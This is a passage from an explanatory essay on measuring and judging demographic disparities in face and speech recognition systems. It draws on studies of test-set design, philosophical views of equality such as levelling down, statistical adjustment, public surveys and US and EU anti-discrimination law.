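Results that Wu and Bowyer report for Asian faces show the effects of data and design side by side. They set the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000 and measured how often each network wrongly rejected a matching pair. MS1MV2 and Glint360K are training sets, and Glint360K is the larger:

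| Network | Training set | Men rejected | Women rejected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | Glint360K | 7.0% | 18.8% | 11.8 |
| 100 layers | MS1MV2 | 6.9% | 18.4% | 11.6 |
| 100 layers | Glint360K | 3.2% | 10.0% | 6.8 |

Using a deeper network reduced the gap about as much as using the larger training set. But the relative disparity was worse after both changes. Women's rejection rate was 2.7 times men's in the first two rows and 3.1 times in the last, although far fewer people of either sex were rejected.

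In 2023, Samuel Dooley and colleagues took this idea further by using software to search for network designs and training settings that were both accurate and fair, without changing the training data. On two widely used face datasets, they found networks that were more accurate and had smaller gender disparities than existing designs, including some with methods intended to reduce bias. This is strong evidence that data are not the only cause of these disparities. However, the researchers still had to choose a fairness metric to guide the search.

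### Making the test photographs comparable

Many "balanced" tests have equal numbers of people and photographs in each group. Wu and Bowyer showed that these numbers matter little for one-to-one matching. The distribution of similarity scores was much the same in samples of 200 people with 15 photographs each, 100 people with 20, and 50 people with 25, though larger samples still give more precise error rates. Head pose, brightness and image quality matter much more, and existing balanced tests did not control them.

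Wu and Bowyer therefore built their own test set from VGGFace2. They removed blurred and badly lit photographs, kept only faces turned close to the camera, and corrected many of the identity labels. The table compares it with Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), giving each group's FMR as a multiple of the rate for white men:

| Group | BFW | Wu and Bowyer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 16 |
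| Black women | 36 | 30 |
| Indian women | 33 | 25 |
| Indian men | 32 | 14 |
| Asian men | 23 | 10 |
| Black men | 16 | 5 |
| White women | 8 | 2.4 |

Most of the disparities were much smaller in the new test, so differences between photographs and mistakes in the labels probably inflated the old ones. But Black women still had 30 times as many false matches as white men. A developer using BFW would have focused on Asian women, while the new test suggests that Black women face the largest disparity. Wu and Bowyer used software to guess the race and gender of people in the new set, rather than sorting them by self-reported race.

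Matching more characteristics does not always shrink a disparity. Women's hairstyles often cover more of the face, so Wu and Bowyer selected pairs in which similar areas were visible. With one face matcher, this reduced the gap (*d′*) between Black men's and Black women's same-person scores from 0.31 to 0.24. When they also removed men with facial hair, the gap rose to 0.68. Beards may have made men harder to recognize, which would have partly hidden the gap.

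In 2025, Paul Jonas Kurz and colleagues used software to search combinations of 40 non-demographic facial characteristics. The gender gap vanished when men and women shared certain combinations, and the researchers concluded that the gap came from social conventions about appearance, not biology. Because the software looked for combinations that closed the gap, some could have done so by chance. The result is most convincing for combinations that also close the gap on new photographs.

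Backgrounds can affect other image tests. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) made small changes to images from four benchmarks, including FACET. Hiding 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed the measured gender bias of models that generate text about images by up to 175%. Testers therefore can't assume that the original score measured a response to gender.

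### Three meanings of balance

A tester can balance the number of people, match their shares of the population, or make the photographs equally difficult. Suppose the airport gate wrongly rejects 1% of genuine travellers in good light and 9% in dim light, whichever group they belong to. In daily use, 20% of group A's photographs and 60% of group B's are dim. Three tests of 1,000 people would give these results on average:

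| Test | People in A / B | FNMR, A | FNMR, B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 500 / 500 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Population shares | 900 / 100 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| Equal numbers, 40% dim in each group | 500 / 500 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Sampling equal numbers from each group cuts the margin of error on the rejection rate for group B, the smaller group, from nearly five points to about two. Sampling by population share gives the best estimate of how many travellers the gate will reject in total. Matching the lighting shows that the gate treats similar photographs alike, but it hides that the gate rejects travellers in group B more than twice as often.

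The tester also has to decide what makes photographs equally difficult. Wu and Bowyer selected photographs by skin brightness, but darker skin needs more light to look equally bright. Their test may therefore leave out many ordinary photographs of darker-skinned people. A tester could instead choose pairs of photographs on which an existing face matcher makes the same number of errors for every group. That matcher would then show no disparity on the test, however badly it performed for one group in everyday use.

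### Who supplies the data

Adding under-represented people to a dataset can expose them to new harms. Prospect reports an allegation that Google sent contractors to American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. The photographs might have made a product work better for people with dark skin, but someone who urgently needs money can't easily refuse such an offer.

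Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* warns that organizations may put people in the wrong category or use their data in ways those people did not expect. These risks are greatest for marginalized groups, whose data a fairness test often needs most. A more accurate system can also harm the people who supplied the data if police use it to watch them more closely.

FHIBE addresses several of these problems by paying participants, letting them withdraw and restricting how others may use their photographs. But its rules rely on individual consent. Supporters of *data sovereignty* argue that a community should also have authority over data about its members or its language. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, published in 2019, call for communities to control such data and share in the benefits.

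Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put this idea into practice with speech. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recordings in Māori in ten days, then used them to build its own speech recognition system. It declined to give the recordings to outside companies because it wanted Māori people to decide how others used them and to benefit from any products. This can leave a global company's system less accurate in Māori. Someone who judges fairness only by error rates would count that as a loss, but the community may reasonably care more about control of the recordings.

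### What a perfect dataset would leave open

If a border agency had an unlimited test set with correct labels and freely consenting participants, it could measure each system's exact error rates for any group at any threshold. It could also detect intersectional disparities that small tests miss, and rule out chance and mislabelling as explanations for them.

The agency would still have to decide which disparities matter. The summary scores would still rank systems A and B in opposite orders, because the conflict came from the formulas and not from uncertainty about the rates. The test could show that one system rejects 300 more genuine travellers a month and another admits one more impostor, but it could not show how many delayed travellers are as bad as one impostor.

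More data would make it harder to avoid choosing a tolerance. In small studies, the margin of error often serves as the tolerance, but it shrinks as the test grows. With about 315,000 people in each group, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an FNMR of 2.0% and one of 2.1%. With enough data, even a difference of one rejection in a million would be statistically significant. The agency would have to say how large a difference it considered acceptable, and why.

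The agency would also still have to choose which groups to compare. A perfect dataset would let it compare people by age, accent, height, hairstyle or any combination of recorded characteristics, and some of those comparisons would almost certainly show a disparity. Even if the data proved that hairstyle caused a gap between women and men, the agency would still need to decide whether that made the gap unfair.

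Data can inform these decisions. The agency could record how long rejected travellers wait and whether they miss flights, or ask travellers which errors they consider worst. It could also reject any system that makes more errors of both kinds for every group than an available alternative. But two officials could accept all those findings and still disagree, because one wants the fewest errors overall and the other wants to help the worst-served group first.

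## Deciding which disparities are unfair

The two border officials disagree about an ethical question that philosophers were debating long before anyone applied it to AI. *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (2023) treats "fairness" in AI as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas, so two people can both demand fairness and want different systems.

### What each position would choose

Suppose a bank has to choose between two speech recognition systems for its helpline. System J gets 4% of group A's words wrong and 9% of group B's. System K gets 10% wrong for each group.

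Someone who believes in *strict equality* would choose K because it has the smaller gap between groups. Someone who gives *priority to the worst off* would choose J because the error rate for its worst-served group is 9%, compared with 10% for K. Someone who wants the most *total benefit* would also choose J, which has an average error rate of 6.5% if the groups are the same size. *Sufficiency* requires a usable service for everyone. If callers can cope with at most 9% of words being wrong, only J passes, but if they can cope with 10%, both pass.

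Only strict equality favours K. Two more systems separate the other positions:

| System | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Gap (points) | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4% | 9% | 5 | 9% | 6.5% |
| K | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| L | 8% | 8% | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| M | 1% | 11% | 10 | 11% | 6% |

L is best for the worst-served group, M makes the fewest errors overall, and nobody has a reason to prefer K to L. With a limit of 10%, sufficiency rules out M but does not rank the other three. Many people who give priority to the worst off also care about everyone else, but count an error as more serious if it affects people who already face many errors. One way to do this is to square each group's error rate and add the results. J is best by this measure, with the lowest total at 97, followed by M at 122, L at 128 and K at 200.

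A well-known drawback of total benefit is that the smaller a group is, the less its errors count. If 90% of callers belong to group A, M's average error rate falls to 2%, compared with 4.5% for J, so M looks even better although it still gets 11% of group B's words wrong.

Worst-group performance is also only a rough version of the priority view. Philosophers usually use "worst off" to mean the people whose lives are worst overall, who may not be the people with the highest error rate. If group B were executives calling from their cars and group A were people on low incomes trying to stop a late fee, the priority view could favour improving the system for group A first.

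### Disrespect and domination

Some philosophers think unfairness lies in the relations between people, and that error rates are at most evidence of it. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that nobody can say how far equality should extend without first explaining the different ways inequality can be bad. For example, it may stigmatize people or put them under someone else's power.

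Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, apply this kind of view to speech. Every recognition system sorts sounds into categories, which is morally neutral. They argue that the sorting becomes wrongful discrimination when it treats some people's speech as less worthy of recognition. Their example is a system with a systematic and persistent gap in accuracy, 95% for standard dialects and 70% for African American English. They also draw on Hellman's idea of *compounding injustice*, which means adding a new disadvantage to one that an earlier injustice caused. Employers and teachers have long penalized people for speaking African American English, so a system that recognizes it less accurately adds to an existing injustice.

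In Choi and Choi's argument, whether a gap in accuracy expresses disrespect depends on a group's history and on what developers did, such as collecting recordings mainly from speakers of standard dialects, saying little about the resulting disparity, and leaving other speakers to adapt. They accept that temporary changes of voice, such as those caused by a cold, rarely carry this kind of harm. On this view, J could be disrespectful if its developers had never tried to record group B, and acceptable if they had tried hard and failed. Switching to K would not help, because making group A's transcripts worse shows no respect for group B. But the theory has no threshold for how large a gap must be to count as disrespectful, so the bank would still need to get one from somewhere else.

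The theory does suggest new things to measure. If two people both order a pizza by voice, but one takes 30 seconds and the other takes three minutes because they have to repeat themselves, a test that counts only completed orders will show no disparity. Choi and Choi call the extra time "temporal taxation". They estimate that if each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to correct, errors could add two to three minutes to a five-minute customer service call for a speaker of African American English. That is only about a dozen corrections, so they must be assuming that most wrong words don't need correcting. Their estimate is an illustration, and a tester would have to time real calls to find the actual delay.

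Choi and Choi also object that the system controls the pace of the conversation and can make callers repeat themselves endlessly, with no way to negotiate. This is a complaint about domination, and better accuracy would only partly address it. A face recognition system that identified every protester correctly would satisfy every metric based on error rates, but could still give a government power that people could not resist.

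### Levelling down

If the bank replaced J with K, group A's error rate would rise from 4% to 10% and group B's from 9% to 10%. The gap would close, but both groups would be worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods work this way in practice, making either every group or the better-served groups worse off. They criticize researchers for pursuing strict equality by default without measuring or reporting the resulting harm, which would need to be justified. In the extreme case, an airport gate would achieve equality by rejecting every traveller.

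Levelling down can also be insulting. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss *Palmer v. Thompson*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The closures treated residents equally because nobody could use the pools, but Black residents could see that the city preferred having no pools to having desegregated ones.

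The usual egalitarian reply is that equality is one value among several. K is better than J in one respect and worse overall. Suppose someone scores each system by adding its average error rate to the gap multiplied by a weight, *w*, and prefers the lower score:

J: 6.5 + 5*w*

K: 10

A system that gets everything wrong: 100

The useless system beats J only if *w* is above 18.7, so nearly any sensible weight avoids choosing it. But K beats J if *w* is above 0.7, meaning that one point of gap matters more than 70% as much as one point of average error. Egalitarians who care that much about the gap must still say that the bank should choose K, although nobody gains. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that the usual reply is inadequate against this version of the objection.

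Another reply is that equality is a duty institutions have in how they treat people, rather than a feature that makes outcomes better. A government that owes its citizens equal service may have to withdraw a service that it can only provide unequally. In 2017, the University of California, Berkeley, removed more than 20,000 recorded lectures from public view after the US Justice Department found that many lacked usable captions for deaf people. Hearing viewers lost the lectures without any benefit to deaf viewers. But in a 2022 settlement, the university agreed to make nearly all its online material accessible. A duty of equal treatment can therefore produce a result like K in the short run while putting pressure on an institution to provide something like L.

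The levelling-down objection also assumes that the worse-served group gains nothing, which may be untrue when people compete. Suppose an employer ranks candidates using transcripts of their interviews. With J, group B's transcripts contain more than twice as many errors as group A's, so candidates from group B may rank below equally good candidates from group A. With K, everyone's transcripts are worse, but the ranking may be fairer, so people in group B could get more jobs. The objection is much stronger for a medical scan or a call to an emergency service, where an accurate result for one person doesn't disadvantage anyone else.

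Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a level of performance that a system must reach for every group. This turns sufficiency into a metric. If the bank allowed at most 9% of words to be wrong for any group, J and L would pass and K and M would fail, and making the system worse for anyone would not help the bank meet the target. The level is hard to set. A limit of 12% would pass M, even though M makes eleven times as many errors for one group as for the other.

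### Adjusting for noise

Suppose a speech system has a word error rate (WER) of 5% in quiet and 20% in noise, for both groups. Group A speaks in quiet 80% of the time, and group B only 20% of the time. Their overall WERs are:

A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%

If a tester compares the groups at the same noise level, the nine-point gap disappears. This works like *conditional statistical parity*, which *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes as allowing a disparity that legitimate attributes can explain. In hiring, for example, an employer might compare men and women with the same education and experience.

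Both results are correct. The adjusted comparison shows that the system responds to the two groups in the same way, and the unadjusted one shows that people in group B get more than twice as many errors. Which result matters depends partly on where the noise came from. If the testers recorded group B in a noisier room, the noise is an accident of the test and they should adjust for it. The old cassette tapes in the study by Koenecke and colleagues may be an example, since recordings of Black speakers do not generally come from old cassettes.

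If people in group B speak in noisier places, adjusting for noise leaves a condition they experience every day out of the comparison. *BaBE* (2023) warns that an explanatory attribute may depend on group membership, and so may carry the bias the tester is looking for. If group B's noise results from past discrimination in jobs or housing, even a consistent system can pass that injustice on.

The adjusted result also hides a choice that the developer makes. Suppose there is money for one improvement:

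| | WER in quiet | WER in noise | Group A overall | Group B overall | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 20% | 8% | 17% | 9 |
| Improve quiet speech | 2% | 20% | 5.6% | 16.4% | 10.8 |
| Improve noisy speech | 5% | 8% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 1.8 |

Group A gains equally from either project, but group B gains far more from the second. The adjusted gap is zero in all three rows, so a tester who reported only that gap could not tell the projects apart. Noise is a reasonable excuse if the developer has already done what is practical about it, but a poor one if the developer chose to improve quiet speech because most of the company's customers work in offices.

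Adjustment can reverse a result. If the system had WERs of 4% in quiet and 18% in noise for group B, it would be more accurate for group B than for group A in both conditions, but group B's overall WER would still be 15.2%, nearly twice group A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) uses it to warn that a disparity may look like discrimination and turn out to be acceptable once all the information is known. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat the explanation for a disparity as proof that nobody has to do anything about it.

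A company that chooses its own adjustments can excuse almost any disparity. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that conditional parity lets decision makers game the test, and *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) adds that this risk is greatest when the chosen attribute is a good proxy for the protected group. A tester who adjusted for income, neighbourhood, type of phone and grammar might find no racial disparity left in a speech system, because together those attributes nearly identify a speaker's race. The safest practice is to publish the unadjusted gap first, then justify each adjustment and show how much of the gap it removes.

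### Hairstyle and dialect

Part of the gap between women and men in face recognition accuracy comes from hairstyles, which *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) attributes to gendered social conventions. This explanation does not establish that the system is fair.

At an airport gate, this conclusion may be reasonable. The airport could put up a sign asking travellers to move their hair away from their faces, which takes a second. But the request would be much more serious for a woman who covers part of her face for religious reasons. In a police search, the person in the photograph never gets the chance to make such a change. How far the explanation excuses the disparity therefore depends on who would have to change and how much of a burden the change would be for them.

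Kotwal and Marcel say that a fairness comparison assumes the groups differ only in the demographic attribute, and that comparing people in face masks with people without them would be unsuitable. Their advice helps isolate a cause, but it would be wrong for a tester who wanted to know how an identity check treats a community in which many people cover their faces.

Dialect is harder to separate from the group than hairstyle is. Koenecke and colleagues compared matched phrases, which in effect adjusted for grammar, a part of the dialect itself. Choi and Choi argue that accent and dialect are so closely tied to identity and community that most people cannot simply speak differently. Telling them to do so repeats an old demand that they give up their way of speaking to be understood. Anyone who adjusts for dialect on the grounds that it, not the system, causes the disparity has already assumed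 that the speakers should be the ones to adapt.

Whether it is fair to require standard language depends on the setting. Air traffic controllers and pilots have to use standard phrases, because a misunderstanding could kill people. A bank has no similar reason to require standard grammar from someone who wants to check a balance.

Even the choice of reference transcript can create a disparity. Choi, Teleki and colleagues, in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, study people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. These speakers' hesitations and false starts can be medically meaningful. In one example, the same output from the same recording has a WER of 9.81% or 17.38%, depending on which professional convention the reference transcript follows. That difference is almost as large as the gap between groups in the noise example. They argue that enforcing one convention is an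 *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, because it treats meaningful speech as a mistake. They propose reporting the whole range of WERs across legitimate conventions. This makes the choice of convention visible, but a company could still quote the lower end of the range unless someone decided which convention suited the use.

### What people say is fair

If experts can't agree, one alternative is to ask the public. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries. In scenarios about hiring, an employee award and a school art prize, participants chose among demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and *quantitative parity*, which means selecting the same number of people from each group, regardless of group size.

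Nationality made more difference than gender or religion. Quantitative parity was the most popular choice in France, equal opportunity in Japan and the United States, and equalized odds in China, although the Chinese results varied by scenario. Between 30% and 40% of people in each country chose the same metric in all three scenarios.

Many participants did not understand the options. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 answered at least half of the eight comprehension questions correctly, and Sasaki and colleagues excluded the rest. If every question had four answers to choose from, as the first ones did, someone guessing would pass about 11% of the time. Only 241 people passed in France, and about 100 of them could have been guessing. The English questionnaire printed with the paper also describes demographic parity in the same words as quantitative parity. If American participants saw that text, some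 may have rejected a metric that nobody had explained to them.

Earlier surveys summarized by Sasaki and colleagues conflict with these results and with one another. Americans judging predictions about crime and skin cancer mostly chose demographic parity, while small groups discussing child welfare slightly preferred equalized odds. *EARN Fairness* (2024) asked 18 people without technical training to choose metrics and then negotiate. Nine put a form of individual fairness first, and nobody put demographic parity first. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) points out that asking people about group metrics has a basic problem, because even people with a college education often cannot work out group percentages in their heads.

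People also change their minds when they learn why a gap exists. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical training, about a system that detects cancer. In a typical question, a model trained only on one race was 88% accurate and a model trained only on the other was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible final systems:

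| Final system | Accuracy, race A | Accuracy, race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap. They were most willing to accept the gap if the better-served group had supplied less training data, perhaps because this suggested that the other group's cancers were harder to detect.

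The low rating for the second system fits the levelling-down objection, because race A loses five points. But participants also tended to rate the first system as less fair than leaving the gap alone, even though it harms nobody and detects cancer more accurately in race B. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the original accuracies. Some may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for race B. Either way, this result is not a good reason to leave an avoidable gap in cancer detection.

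Surveys are more useful for learning which errors people mind and which explanations convince them than for choosing a fairness formula. A majority can also be wrong about what it owes a minority. If most callers think it fair that a phone system makes more mistakes with an unfamiliar accent, people with that accent still have just as much reason to complain.

### American law

Courts have to decide cases even though philosophers disagree about fairness, so the law has its own tests. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, as a rule of thumb for hiring. They generally treat a selection rate that fails it as evidence of *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group more than another. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A worker can still win by showing that the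 employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

The rule works badly for comparing error rates. A gate that accepted every traveller from group A and wrongly rejected one in five from group B would have acceptance rates of 100% and 80%, and would just pass. System J, which gets 96% of group A's words right and 91% of group B's, would pass easily with a ratio of 95%. If a tester compared its error rates of 4% and 9% instead, the ratio would be 44% and the system would fail.

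The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, arguing that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organizations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute by order, so workers can still sue. States can also pass their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

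The 1991 law also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Setting a separate threshold for each group is one way to equalize false match rates, but an employer could not legally use this method to equalize results on a hiring test.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The auditor compares selection rates or scores across groups, but the law sets no pass mark. Choi and Choi want such audits to measure the extra time and effort that a system demands from each group. They also criticize the usual practice of making disabled people request accommodations. They argue that speech recognition should be accessible from the start, just as a building should have a ramp before anyone in a wheelchair arrives.

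### European law

European Union law sets no ratio like four-fifths. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Accent and dialect are not protected in themselves, so a speaker would have to show a link to ethnic origin.

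The necessity test comes closer to the moral question than a ratio does. A bank could say that its voice system has the legitimate aim of answering calls cheaply. A court could then ask whether the bank could have reduced group B's errors by using a better microphone filter or letting callers reach a person.

Some legal scholars have proposed a statistic to help courts with such cases. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a disadvantaged group's share of the bad results with its share of the good ones, after allowing for an explanatory attribute. Suppose each group gives a voice system 1,000 commands, and the system fails on 5% of commands in quiet and 20% in noise:

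| | Failed commands (A / B) | Group B's share of failures | Successful commands (A / B) | Group B's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 40 / 10 | 20% | 760 / 190 | 20% |
| Noise | 40 / 160 | 80% | 160 / 640 | 80% |
| All | 80 / 170 | 68% | 920 / 830 | 47% |

Overall, group B has 68% of the failures and 47% of the successes. If the court accepts noise as an explanation, the disparity disappears. The scholars who proposed the statistic therefore want courts, not the company, to choose the explanatory attributes case by case, although a judge may know little about how noise affects speech recognition.

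As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data in advance for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. In limited circumstances, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, because they need to identify groups to find disparities between them. The data must reflect the setting where people will use the system, so testing only in quiet conditions would not be enough for a system meant for factories.

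The Act leaves it to the older laws to define when a disparity becomes discrimination. Its high-risk list includes police searches for an unknown person but exempts systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so the duty would probably not apply to the airport gate. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, so the duty does not bind anyone yet in late 2026. The directives on discrimination already apply, whether or not a company uses AI.

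### Who decides

Developers usually choose the metric, because they run the tests. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) says that this choice needs "a moral, not a technical, justification", which engineers are not specially trained to give. Howard and colleagues suggest weighting false matches and missed matches in policing by how much each harms society, but the police, the victims of crime and the people most likely to be falsely matched may judge those harms differently.

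The people who experience the errors have the best claim to be heard, since they know what the errors do to them. Researchers rarely involve them in deciding which disparities are unfair. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of speech recognition research, found no machine learning papers in which the speakers helped define fairness or led an audit. The negotiations in *EARN Fairness* show that involving them is possible on a small scale, but that participants may not agree. If they don't, an elected government or a regulator would have to decide, and could at least hear from them first.

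Whoever decides which disparities are unfair may get it wrong, so people need a way to challenge the decision. An individual complaint is not enough, because a caller whom the bank's system mishears doesn't know whether it mishears everyone or mainly people with the same accent. To challenge the disparity, someone outside the bank needs the error rates for each group, the tolerance the bank chose, the adjustments it made and its reasons. They also need a regulator or court that can order a change. In the meantime, the caller needs a way to speak to a person.

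People in Britain had no such opportunity with the search system for the Police National Database. Police chiefs weighed lost leads against false matches before the Home Office released the error rates, and the Black women whom the system was most likely to match falsely had no chance to object at the time.
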